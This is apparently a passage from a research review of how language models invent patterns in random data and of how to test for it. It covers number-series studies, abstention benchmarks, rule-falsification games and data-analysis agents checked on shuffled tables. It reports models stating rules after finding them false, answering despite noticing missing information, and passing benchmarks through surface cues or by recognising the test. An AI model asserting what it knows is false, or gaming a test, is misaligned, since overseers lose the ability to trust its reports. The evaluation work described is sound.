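The researchers compared five models with the majority answers from an earlier experiment on 606 people. As the number of examples grew, people strongly favoured the narrowest rule that fitted. With a plain prompt, the models mostly did not, and only GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples. When the researchers added the properties of each number to the prompt, for example that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, GPT-4o's answers were close to people's. It had scored 0.98 out of 1 when asked directly about such properties, so it could already identify them but did not use them unprompted.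 Results for the other four models were less consistent. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may not need the added properties.

Some of the failure under the plain prompt may have come from a readiness to say yes. Llama 3 8B answered "yes" to 85% of the queries, while people did so for 24%. The study measured how closely a model's answers matched each rule with the F1 score, which is twice the number of correct yeses divided by the combined count of yeses and numbers that fit the rule. A program that says yes to every number gets 0.67 for "even numbers" and 0.13 for "powers of two", so it would appear to prefer the broader rule although it has no preference. For the examples 2, 16 and 4, a better measure would be d′, with the remaining powers of two (1, 8, 32 and 64) as the signal and the other even numbers as the noise.

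The study also had no null items, since every set of examples fitted at least two rules. Adding them would be easy, because "any number from 1 to 100" is just the broadest rule, with 100 members. By the same formula, 2, 16 and 4 favour powers of two over random numbers by (100/7)³, or about 2,900 to 1. A set such as 23, 58 and 71 fits none of the study's 33 rules, so a model that applied the size principle would have no rule narrower than "any number" to prefer.

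## Finding out why a model invented a rule or refused one

O3's reversed-digits rule for the random series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 fails at the third number. The contradicted-rule rate counts the error but doesn't explain it. There are four possible causes:

- The model cannot check the rule, because it makes mistakes when it applies the rule to the numbers.
- The model could check the rule but answers without doing so.
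- The model checks the rule, finds that it fails, and states it anyway.
- The model takes the question as a demand for an answer and supplies the best rule it has.

These causes can combine. A model that treats "explain the regularity" as an order may skip the check or disregard its result. The causes are still worth separating because they need different remedies. A calculator helps a model that gets the arithmetic wrong, but not one that disregards the result.

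### Four diagnostic conditions

To separate the causes, the designer runs the same null items again and changes one thing at a time.

| Condition | What changes | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh check | In a new conversation, the model sees the series and its own rule, and says whether the rule gives every number | If it accepts contradicted rules, it cannot check them |
| Code tool | The model can run a program before it answers | If contradicted rules disappear, checking by hand was the obstacle; if it never runs the program on its rule, it is probably not checking |
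| Reasoning budget | The model gets a small, medium or large limit on its reasoning | If contradicted rules become rarer with a larger budget, it had too little room to check |
| Null answer allowed | The prompt permits "no pattern" | If false rules disappear, it was treating the question as a demand |

The fresh check must include rules that fit, because a model that rejects every rule would otherwise look like a perfect checker. One of o3's rules from the grading trial, which looks absurd but fits all five numbers in 85, 1, 3, 34, 1, would make a good control. The rule takes the highest common factor of 8 and 5, which is 1, and then their difference, which is 3. It then makes a two-digit number, 34, from that difference and the repeated digit sum of 85 (8 + 5 = 13, and 1 + 3 = 4). The last number is the highest common factor of 3 and 4, which is 1 again.

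A code tool can also affect how a model searches for rules, as well as how it checks them. A model that can run programs can try thousands of candidate rules, so it may find more that fit the data by accident. Its contradicted-rule rate would then fall while its false-rule rate stayed the same or rose.

More reasoning doesn't always help either. In the chess task used by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 inferred one of the hidden rules 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models managed less than 25%. The researchers argue that error is U-shaped, falling as a model reasons for longer and then rising again. This comes from a mathematical model in which each step corrects part of the remaining error and adds some noise. If every step has the same weight, those two effects give an error after N steps of

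L + (b₀ − L)rᴺ,

where b₀ is the initial error, r is between 0 and 1, and L is the level at which correction and noise balance. This expression moves steadily towards L and never turns back. The U-shape therefore depends on unequal steps or on a further term for badly chosen sub-questions, and a designer shouldn't assume it. Testing at least three budgets would reveal a turning point that two could miss.

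None of the four conditions directly detects a model that finds a rule to be wrong but still gives it as the answer. To detect this, the designer has to search the reasoning trace (the text a reasoning model writes before its answer) for a check that the rule failed, and see whether the model gave the same rule anyway.

### O3's verdict on its own rules

Ishikawa and colleagues asked whether reasoning models are unable to verify their rules or assert rules that they recognise as wrong. Some evidence comes from o3, which both explained the series and graded the explanations. When grading, it rejected 48 of the roughly 72 rules it had stated for the random series. The researchers conclude that o3 generated false patterns even when it recognised them as incorrect.

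But as judge, o3 had the different task of deciding whether a finished rule explained the series, and "incorrect explanation" was one of the possible replies. The prompt also described how the series had been generated, so o3 could have rejected a rule simply because it had read that the series was random. This can't be the whole explanation, since o3 had the same information when it accepted about 24 invented rules. In the grading trial, it also agreed with the researchers about which of its own five answers were acceptable.

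The result shows only that o3 could often reject its own false rules when a prompt asked it to assess them and revealed the generating rule. An inability to check therefore probably doesn't explain most of the 48. But o3 may not have checked them before answering, in which case it hadn't recognised them as wrong at the time. The paper's discussion is also inconsistent here, because it later suggests that o3 and o4-mini confirm ideas they are poorly equipped to evaluate.

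Allowing the null answer cut o3's contradicted rules from 48 to 6, which suggests that o3 had treated the original question as a demand for a rule. It is less clear that o3 was withholding the rules it had found to be wrong. Two-thirds of its rules contradicted the numbers under the original prompt, compared with 6 of 13 under the prompt that allowed "random" as an answer. If o3 had withheld rules regardless of whether they fitted, the share of contradicted rules would still have been this low about 10% of the time.

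A better experiment would have four steps:

1. Ask a model to explain random series, and keep each rule with its reasoning trace.
2. Run the rules as code to find out which ones the numbers contradict.
3. Ask the model to check every rule in a fresh conversation, revealing the generating rule in half of the conversations and mixing in rules that fit.
4. Search the original traces for rules that the model tested, found wrong and then stated.

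Comparing the two halves of step 3 would show how much the generating rule affects the verdicts. Step 4 addresses the researchers' claim itself, but it requires a model with a readable trace. Jin and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ on their own machines for this reason.

### Evidence from unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some lack necessary information, some rest on a false premise, and some have no known answer. In the paper's introductory example, a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give without stating the dog's weight. For several mathematics and science datasets, the researchers made unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question of an ordinary problem, so each one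 has the original as an answerable version.

In a comparison of two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics, where this training improves accuracy. Raising one model's budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens helped it solve more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on the unanswerable ones, and sometimes less. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found, across six model families, that reasoning models tended to abstain less well than their ordinary counterparts.

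The finding does not transfer directly to rule discovery. Under the original number-series prompt, the three reasoning models gave the null answer more often than GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 did, which is the opposite of what the finding would predict. However, these models are not matched pairs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The tasks also differ, because an unanswerable question lacks something the answer requires, whereas a null item is complete and has a correct answer, "no pattern". *AbstentionBench* also counts a caveat as an abstention. Its results are better evidence of how readily models answer than of whether they can tell random data from ordered data.

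### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning traces often express doubt before a definite final answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to check separately whether each trace mentioned the missing information and whether the final answer abstained. The table divides the unanswerable questions by outcome.

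| Model and prompt | Did not notice | Noticed but answered | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, ordinary prompt | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
| The same, told to check the information first | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-Thinking 30B, ordinary prompt | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| The same, told to check the information first | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |

One instruction removed most of the "noticed but answered" cases, so whether these two models answer despite detecting a problem seems to depend largely on what the prompt appears to require. The models also detected more of the problems with the instruction, so it helped with checking too.

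Models don't always abstain when they are allowed to. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five open reasoning models to reply "I don't know" if a mathematics problem was unsolvable. On one set of unanswerable problems, the models did so only 17% to 54% of the time. Otherwise, they invented a missing detail or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, the models could correctly abstain in more than half of the cases where they had run out of space.

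The researchers also asked the models at each interruption why the problem was unanswerable, and often got a correct explanation. But the question itself tells the model that the problem is unanswerable, so a correct explanation is weak evidence that the model had already noticed the flaw. Their other test avoids this problem by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers could separate answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. The information was therefore present, but this doesn't show that the models used it.

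For number series, the corresponding measure is how often a model states a rule after writing in its trace that the rule fails. The remedy Gu and colleagues propose is harder to apply to series. They train a model to determine whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it isn't. A missing weight is apparent from the start, but a model has to search for a rule before it can conclude that a series has none.

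### Rewards for answering

Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive to guess. Adding null items to a test of rule discovery partly corrects it, because "no pattern" can earn a point like any other answer. "Cannot tell" still scores no better than a wrong answer unless wrong answers are penalized.

Evidence from training partly supports the argument. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models saved after each stage of training. Abstention fell after the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. But on questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply when the model was learning to imitate example answers, possibly because few of the examples had missing context.

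Gu and colleagues changed the reward directly. Their basic training gave 1 point for a correct answer or a justified abstention, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. It raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 18.6% to 52.7% in one model and from 21.1% to 63.6% in the other. Under this reward, if u is the probability that a question is unanswerable and p is the chance of solving it if it is answerable, abstaining pays when

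2u − 1 > (1 − u)p.

A model that could solve any answerable question should therefore abstain when it is more than 67% sure that the question is unanswerable, and a model that could solve none should abstain when it is more than 50% sure. The same reward could train a model to answer "no pattern", but the items that do have patterns would need to be hard enough that guessing "no pattern" lowers the model's reward.

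### Describing images that are not there

Some models also describe images they haven't been given. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to models without the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details over 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most did so 90–100% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or made no diagnosis.

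The question "What does this scan show?" implies that there is a scan, just as "explain the regularity" implies that there is a rule. Both studies therefore test whether a model accepts a false assumption. But a model can notice that an image is missing without any search or arithmetic, so the image study doesn't measure how well a model checks a candidate rule.

Its likely cause does have a parallel in rule discovery. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that training data never contain absent images. A model that ignores images can do almost as well in training as one that uses them, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Likewise, a thousand arithmetic series can't distinguish a program that checks every term from one that looks only at the first two.

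### The null answer as an easy way out

A model that finds a series difficult can say "no pattern" instead of searching further. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) calls the equivalent failure over-abstention, in which a model does well on unanswerable questions but rejects many correct answers to answerable ones. The training devised by Gu and colleagues had a side effect of this kind, reducing correct answers to answerable questions from 91.8% to 86.8% in one model and from 97.5% to 93.4% in the other.

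A model that is allowed to answer "random" doesn't necessarily do so on the series it finds hardest. When the prompt allowed that answer, the number of series for which o4-mini found acceptable rules fell from 64 to 27 of the 100 near-difference series, but rose from 21 to 29 of the 81 near-geometric series, which it had originally found harder. O3's results fell from 64 to 51 on the near-difference series and rose from 45 to 53 on the near-geometric series.

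To detect over-abstention, a designer can use several kinds of hard items that contain a pattern, chosen so that the model finds the rule about half the time when the prompt says one exists. The designer then runs the same items with "no pattern" allowed as an answer. Some drop in accuracy is reasonable, because knowing that a rule exists is a good reason to keep looking. If the drop is large and "no pattern" replaces rules the model found before, the model is giving up too early.

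The prompt can also ask for evidence of a search, such as the rules the model tried and the term at which each one failed. Liu and colleagues similarly required a reason for each "I don't know". Their method for encouraging abstention raised one model's abstention rate from 21% to 74%, but the share of abstentions with a correct reason fell from 92% to 84%.

### Passing without the ability

Asadi and colleagues showed that a model can score well using only surface cues. They trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out questions, it beat the leading image models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised the accuracy of ordinary models, which suggests that these models had learned some of the benchmark's patterns.

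| Shortcut | How a model could pass | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | It uses the range, direction or first term of a series | Train a small classifier on these features alone; it should do no better than chance on new items |
| A habit of saying "random" | It answers "no pattern" to anything unfamiliar | Include rule families that were absent from its training |
| Recognition of the test | It recognises the format or has seen the items | Use fresh items in a different setting |

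Matching the surface features of pattern and null items removes the cues the designer has thought of, but a trained classifier may find others. The series 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30, which alternates between doubling and adding 1, would test whether a model says "random" out of habit. A model that had learned to accept only arithmetic and difference series would wrongly call it random. The designer also needs null items from a new generator, in case the model has learned what the old ones look like.

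To check whether a model recognised the test, the designer can present the numbers as daily temperatures or café sales. A higher false-rule rate in the new setting doesn't prove that the model had recognised the original test, because the setting itself may make a pattern more plausible. If the model also gets worse at telling pattern items from null items, its earlier score depended on the familiar format.

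Removing every item that a model can pass by a shortcut risks removing sound items too. Asadi and colleagues cleaned three benchmarks by discarding each question that any of three models answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. If each question has five options, three models guessing independently would eliminate 49% of sound questions by luck. On one five-option test cleaned this way, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing. For number series, it is better to fix the generator and draw new items.

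### Comparing models with people

Ishikawa and colleagues compare their models with Bacon's description of human nature, but they did not test people on the series. The closest human comparison is by Mai and colleagues, who recruited 100 people for each task and collected 100 replies from each model. They excluded people who failed an attention check, which is common practice. They also excluded model replies that made no clear choice, which a test of null answers would need to count.

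The paper's best evidence of a bias comes from a version of the teammate task in which the larger community had the lower share of good deeds (16 of 24, against 9 of 13). GPT-5.2 chose the smaller community only 31% of the time. This is harder to defend than its choice in the original task, because even someone who began by considering every proportion equally likely would now estimate a slightly higher share for the smaller community (66.7% against 65.4%). The paper reports results on this version only for models, so people might make the same choice.

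A fair comparison would give people and models the same series, wording and reply options, including "no pattern" and "cannot tell". People would have enough time and could use paper, plus a calculator or computer if the models had a code tool. Graders would not know who wrote each answer. The sessions would need supervision because online participants could paste the series into a chatbot.

Practice also affects the comparison. The chest X-ray model had trained on a public set of 572,952 questions from the same benchmark, so its win over the radiologists is better evidence of familiarity with the benchmark than of medical skill. In a number-series test, people and models should get the same few practice items, and the designer should report any known training on similar series.

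A hundred replies from one model show how much that model varies, whereas replies from a hundred people show how much people differ from one another. Each person should therefore answer enough pattern and null items to have their own hit rate and false-rule rate. The designer can then report where the model falls among the individuals instead of comparing it with their average, which could hide a few people who find a rule in everything and many who rarely do.

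## Rule-guessing games in which the model chooses its own evidence

In a number-series test, the designer chooses the evidence. Scientists and analysts also have to decide what to look at next, and poor choices can leave a wrong rule unchallenged. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in 1960 with the 2-4-6 task. The player learns that the triple 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule, then proposes other triples and hears after each one whether it fits. Players can announce the rule whenever they think they know it, and can keep playing if they are wrong.

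Players tend to start with a guess such as "even numbers going up by two". They try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time, but the hidden rule is only "any three numbers in increasing order". *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6 of Wason's 29 participants were right on their first announcement and 21 eventually found the rule.

Guessing "even numbers going up by two" is a different form of over-recognition from inventing a rule for random numbers. The triples do have a rule, but the player's version of it is too narrow. The mistake would not raise either the false-rule rate or the contradicted-rule rate, because a rule exists and the player's version fits everything seen so far.

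The size principle favours narrow rules, but only when the examples are drawn at random from those that fit the true rule. When the player picks 8, 10, 12, both rules predict "yes" with certainty, so the answer leaves the odds between them unchanged, however many triples of this kind the player tries.

### Which tests can refute a hypothesis

A positive test is a triple that fits the player's current hypothesis, and a negative test is one that doesn't. Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that a positive test can also refute the hypothesis, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) applies their analysis to language models.

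| The hypothesis is | Player's hypothesis | True rule | A test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Even numbers going up by two | Increasing numbers | Negative: 1, 5, 20 gets an unexpected "yes" |
| Too broad | Increasing numbers | Even numbers going up by two | Positive: 1, 5, 20 gets an unexpected "no" |
| Overlapping | Three even numbers | Increasing numbers | Positive: 6, 4, 2 gets an unexpected "no"; negative: 1, 3, 5 gets an unexpected "yes" |

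If no triple fits both the hypothesis and the true rule, either kind of test can refute the hypothesis. But such a hypothesis contradicts the starting triple, so the player could reject it without any test.

A negative test doesn't always refute a wrong hypothesis. For "even numbers going up by two", 5, 3, 1 is a negative test, but the answer is "no", as the hypothesis predicts. Positive tests work well when a hypothesis is too broad, so preferring them isn't irrational in itself. But Wason's starting triple leads players to hypotheses that are narrower than the rule, the only case in which positive tests can never refute a wrong hypothesis. His participants whose first guess at the rule was right had made 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, compared with 0.24 for the others.

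### FalsifyBench

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 100 games in which the starting examples suggest a rule that is too narrow. The games use words instead of numbers, partly because the 2-4-6 task very likely appears in language models' training data. The hidden rule is one of five broad categories (animal, artifact, body part, food or plant) from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The three starting words come from a subcategory, such as vertebrates when the rule is "animal".

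On each of up to 20 turns, the player either tests three new items, stating its current hypothesis and its reasons, or guesses the rule. In separate calls, the same model acts as the oracle, which sees the hidden rule and judges the tests and guesses. In one game, the starting items were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye. GPT-5.2-Chat guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors", which was wrong. It later tested heart, kidney and lung, which its hypothesis excluded, and learned that they fit the rule. Its next guess, "anatomical body parts", was correct.

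GPT-5.2-Chat had the highest success rate of the 12 models, at 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 41%. Reasoning did not always help, as the small reasoning model GPT-5-Nano won only 12% of its games. Models that relied more on positive tests generally won less often, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 66% to 82% of the tests by models without extended reasoning.

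The researchers had GPT-5-Mini classify how the hypothesis on each test turn related to the true rule. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of these turns. The share of tests that refuted the current hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. It had a correlation of −0.94 with the share of positive tests. This correlation partly follows from the games' design, because only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow.

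Lost games contained more hypotheses that merely overlapped with the rule. For GPT-5.2-Chat, the share of turns with such a hypothesis was 27 percentage points higher in lost games than in won ones. The models also began to guess rules based on spelling. In a lost game about artifacts, GPT-5.2-Chat guessed "contains the letter 'o'", reasoning that "chair", "car" and "computer" all contain one, although only "computer" does.

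In FalsifyBench, GPT-5.2-Chat proposed hypotheses about the words themselves, such as their letters or syllables, in 92% of the games it lost. These hypotheses are the closest thing in the benchmark to a rule invented for random data. However, lost games ran to 20 turns, while the model's wins averaged 5.6, so it had more chances to try such a hypothesis in the games it lost.

### Could the oracle be to blame?

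A player can also lose because the oracle gives it wrong answers, so a human annotator checked one test verdict and one guess verdict from each of the 1,200 games. Most models were between 85% and 95% accurate as oracles. A regression that included both the oracle errors the annotator found and the share of positive tests showed no clear link between those errors and the chance of success, but players with a larger share of positive tests were much less likely to win. Based on the published coefficients, a typical model would win about 75% of games in which a fifth of its tests were positive, and about 20% of games in which four-fifths were.

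The regression is less informative about oracle errors than it appears. Suppose an oracle gives ten verdicts in a game, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. Even when both checked verdicts are right, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight unchecked verdicts is wrong. Many games in the "error-free" group would therefore contain errors, which could hide a real effect.

### Do positive tests cause the failures?

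Stronger models might be better at both choosing tests and inferring rules, so the correlation alone does not show that positive tests cause failure. Comparing games played by the same model removes some of this doubt. GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% of the time in games it lost. But harder games could lead to both more positive tests and more losses. The hardest category, "Artifact", also had the most positive tests.

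Changing how a model tests its guesses gives better evidence, and Jhaveri and colleagues did this with prompts. Their games use number triples and rules such as "all odd" or "descending", and the model alternates between announcing a rule and testing a triple, up to 45 times. Under one prompt, the model has to pick a feature of the last triple and try the opposite. Under another, it has to find two rules, one for triples that fit and one for triples that don't.

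With these prompts, average success rose from 42% to 56%, and the ratio of negative to positive tests rose too. The abstract gives these figures as averages for language models in general, but they match only the six models with reasoning turned on. The five models without reasoning averaged 19%, and gained six points with one prompt but lost six with the other. The results therefore support the view that the choice of tests affects success, at least in reasoning models, although the prompts may also have helped in other ways.

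The choice of tests can't be the whole explanation. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its share of negative tests fell from about 33% to 12%. Testing seems not to have helped GPT-4o, which named the correct rule in 9 of 80 games, each time in its first announcement, before it had tested anything.

### Guessing too early, and waiting too long

*WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) was stricter, allowing up to 30 tests without penalty but only one final answer. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 14 of 50 number rules. OpenAI's o1-preview found 12 and used only eight tests on average, although 30 were allowed. Some near misses were slightly too narrow, such as x < y < z when the true rule was x ≤ y ≤ z.

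Running more tests was not enough either. DeepSeek-V2.5 ran 27 tests per game, about ten of them repeats, and found six rules. The quality of the evidence mattered more. o1-mini found 13 rules using its own tests and 19 when the researchers gave it the tests that a version of GPT-4o had chosen.

The newest models still have trouble gathering evidence. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models decisions that depended on hidden rules, which changed without warning. On a scale where random choices score 0 and the best choices score 100, GPT-6 Sol scored 62 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 67. When the researchers left completed cases in view, so that the models had evidence without seeking it, scores rose by an average of 9.4 points.

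A model also has to stop gathering evidence once it has enough. *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (Louapre, 2026) tests this with Eleusis, a card game in which the player works out a secret rule, such as "colours must alternate", by seeing which cards the game accepts. The player loses one point for each turn and two for each wrong guess, so guessing now is better than waiting a turn only if the player is more than about 67% sure of the rule.

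All the models in Louapre's test were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rules were often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, guessing immediately loses an average of 1.4 points compared with waiting. GPT-5.2 was the best calibrated and made only 0.28 wrong guesses per round, but it waited 3.5 turns on average after reaching the right rule. It therefore lost about six times as many points to delays as to wrong guesses.

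### A game with no rule

None of these games tests whether a model can say that no rule exists, because every game has one. FalsifyBench also tells the player that the starting items share a property. After a wrong guess, the player sees "Incorrect" and can try again, and Llama-4-Maverick made almost seven guesses per game. Even if the benchmark included a game without a rule, the player could take repeated rejections as a hint that there was nothing to find.

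The missing condition is a null game, in which the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability for each new triple but always gives the same answer when a triple is repeated. A program can do this by computing each answer from the triple and a secret seed. If repeated triples could get different answers, a player could detect the randomness by testing the same triple twice.

In one experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three models a starting triple and a list of 12 rules that fitted it, allowed them four tests, and told them that each rule was equally likely. The models found the right rule in 69% to 79% of the games. Four yes-or-no answers can form 16 sequences, which is enough to tell 12 rules apart when one of them is correct. But four tests are far too few to tell whether there is a rule at all. If every rule predicts a different sequence, an oracle that answers at random will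 match one of them in 12 cases out of 16.

The number of queries needed is easy to work out. A given rule matches random answers to q different queries with probability 1/2^q. The chance that at least one of m listed rules matches is therefore at most

m / 2^q.

The player needs at least log₂(m/α) queries to keep this chance below α. The table shows the result for 12 rules. The last column is for the case where half of all games are null and the 12 rules are equally common in the other half.

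| Queries | Null games in which some rule fits (at most) | Chance that a rule exists if exactly one fits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 57% |
| 7 | 9.4% | 91% |
| 9 | 2.3% | 98% |
| 11 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

Doubling the list of rules adds only one query. Keeping accidental fits below 1% takes 11 queries for 12 rules, 14 for 100, and 20 for about 10,000.

In a null game, positive tests (triples that fit the model's hypothesis) work as well as negative ones. The oracle accepts or rejects triples at random, so each positive test has an even chance of refuting the hypothesis, and three positive tests have a seven-in-eight chance of refuting it. A preference for positive tests explains many failures in the 2-4-6 task, but it would not explain why a model states a rule in a null game.

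This changes if the oracle favours one answer. For example, a designer might raise the share of "yes" answers to 80% to match the games that have a rule. A rule that predicts "yes" for 11 queries would then survive all of them 8.6% of the time, instead of 0.05%. A negative test would be far more useful, because it would refute the rule 80% of the time.

In word games, a triple conforms only if all three items do. The program should therefore decide on each item separately and accept it with a probability of 79%, so that it accepts about half of all triples of new items.

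For the full test, the designer can pair each of Jhaveri and colleagues' eight starting triples with each of the 12 rules and each of 12 random oracles, giving 96 games of each kind. The prompt would list the rules, state that half the games follow none of them, and allow up to 15 queries. The player would then give one final answer, which could be a rule, "no rule" or "cannot tell". A correct answer could score 1, a wrong answer −1 and "cannot tell" 0.

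Each query should also lower the score slightly, because otherwise the best policy is always to use every query allowed. Suppose one rule still fits and has a probability p of being right. The chance that the game is null and the next answer reveals it is (1 − p)/2, and this would turn a loss of one point into a gain of one. Another query therefore raises the expected score by 1 − p points, before the deduction. With 12 rules and a deduction of 0.01 points per query, an ideal player who still has one fitting rule should stop after 11 queries.

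The record of queries also helps to explain why a model proposed a false rule that fits every answer it received. It stopped too early if it made only four queries, but was probably unlucky if it made 11 well-chosen ones.

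## Testing agents that analyse data

A data-analysis agent receives a table and a question, writes and runs its own code, and reports a conclusion. For such an agent, the equivalent of a null game is a shuffled table. Suppose a table lists schools with their student-teacher ratios and test results. The designer shuffles the ratios and the test results separately, so each column keeps the same values but the values in a row no longer belong to the same school. Any relation the agent then reports is false as a claim about schools, even if the shuffle has produced a correlation by chance.

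In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) used this control to test GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI. They took 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark built on published research, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent had to explain its conclusion and give a whole number from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). They prompted it to consider statistical significance and to answer "no" if the evidence for a relation was lacking.

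For each dataset, the agent made 100 analyses of the real data and 100 of shuffled data. Each hundred consisted of 20 runs under each of five variations that should not affect the conclusion. The researchers added irrelevant columns, replaced the column names with generic ones, swapped the names around, or began the question with a strong belief that the answer was "yes" or that it was "no". (Swapped names might mislead a careful human too, but the type of variation explained less than 6% of the variance in the answers on every real dataset.)

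### Two checks

The Yes check tests whether the agent's average answer on the real data is above 50. The researchers draw 10,000 new samples from the 100 answers, with repetition, and a dataset passes if fewer than 5% of the sample averages are 50 or lower. The Overlap check compares the answers on real and shuffled data. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each set of answers, with a total area of 1 under each curve, and calculate the area that the two have in common:

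overlap = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx.

An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are separate, and 1 means they are identical. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2. The Overlap check measures discrimination, whereas the Yes check depends on the agent's response criterion, because an agent that always says "yes" would pass the Yes check on any table.

| Question | Average, shuffled | Average, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
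|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do modern humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
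| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
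| Does having children reduce extramarital affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's social learning vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the first. But a user who ran the agent once could have got a "yes" on any of the 11. For eight of them, five to ten runs usually gave the same classification as 100 runs.

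### Mortgages and schools

The agent's answers on the real mortgage and school data are similar. They average 53.5 for mortgages and 55.8 for schools, both significantly above 50 (p = 0.023 and p = 0.002). The overlap differs more, at 0.102 for mortgages and 0.280 for schools. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the agent's "yes" is grounded in the data for mortgages, but for schools is not clearly distinguishable from its behaviour on noise.

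The agent's average fell by 39 points when the researchers shuffled the school data, compared with 24 points for the mortgage data. The shuffled school answers had a standard deviation of 11, so at most about a tenth of them can have been above 50. Most of the overlap must therefore come from runs in which the agent answered "no" on the real data. The agent rarely invented a relation between class size and results, but it was inconsistent about whether the real data contained one. This inconsistency also makes a single run unreliable, but it is a different fault from over-recognition.

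The mortgage result is also fragile. The average over 100 runs is only about two standard errors above 50 (the standard deviation is 16.4, so the standard error is 1.6 points). If 25 runs had given the same average and standard deviation, the dataset would have failed the Yes check. More runs make the average more precise but add no mortgage applicants to the data, so the p-value of 0.023 is evidence about how the agent tends to answer, not about how banks behave.

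### When "no" is the right answer

An agent can fail both checks and still answer correctly. The questions about affairs and reading speed are each about a relation in one direction, but the relation in the data runs the other way, so "no" is the right answer. Published replies also dispute the claim about hurricane names.

A "no" can also be wrong because the agent missed a real pattern. The agent averaged 30 on the capuchin question, although the title of the original 2008 study says that the location of a contest outweighs the advantage of numbers. The question asks about both location and group size, however, so a strict reader might want evidence for each. Shuffled data can't show whether an agent misses real patterns, because they supply only null items, so the designer also needs tables with a known relation.

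Rewolinski and colleagues made such tables by simulation. They fitted a linear model to each dataset, kept its predictions as the signal and added random noise. For the signal to explain a share s of the variation, the noise must have (1 − s)/s times the signal's variance, which is 99 times for 1% and nine times for 10%. They also made tables of pure noise, and ran the agent 25 times on each kind of table. On pure noise, every dataset failed both checks, as it should. With a stronger signal, the answers generally rose and the overlap fell, though not on every dataset. On the affairs and reading data, the answers fell because the added signal pointed in the opposite direction to the relationship in the question.

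### How the agent found relations in shuffled data

The equivalent of the false-rule rate is the share of answers above 50 on shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues report averages and standard deviations instead. The average answer on shuffled data was "no" for every dataset, and they traced the vast majority of exceptions to two causes.

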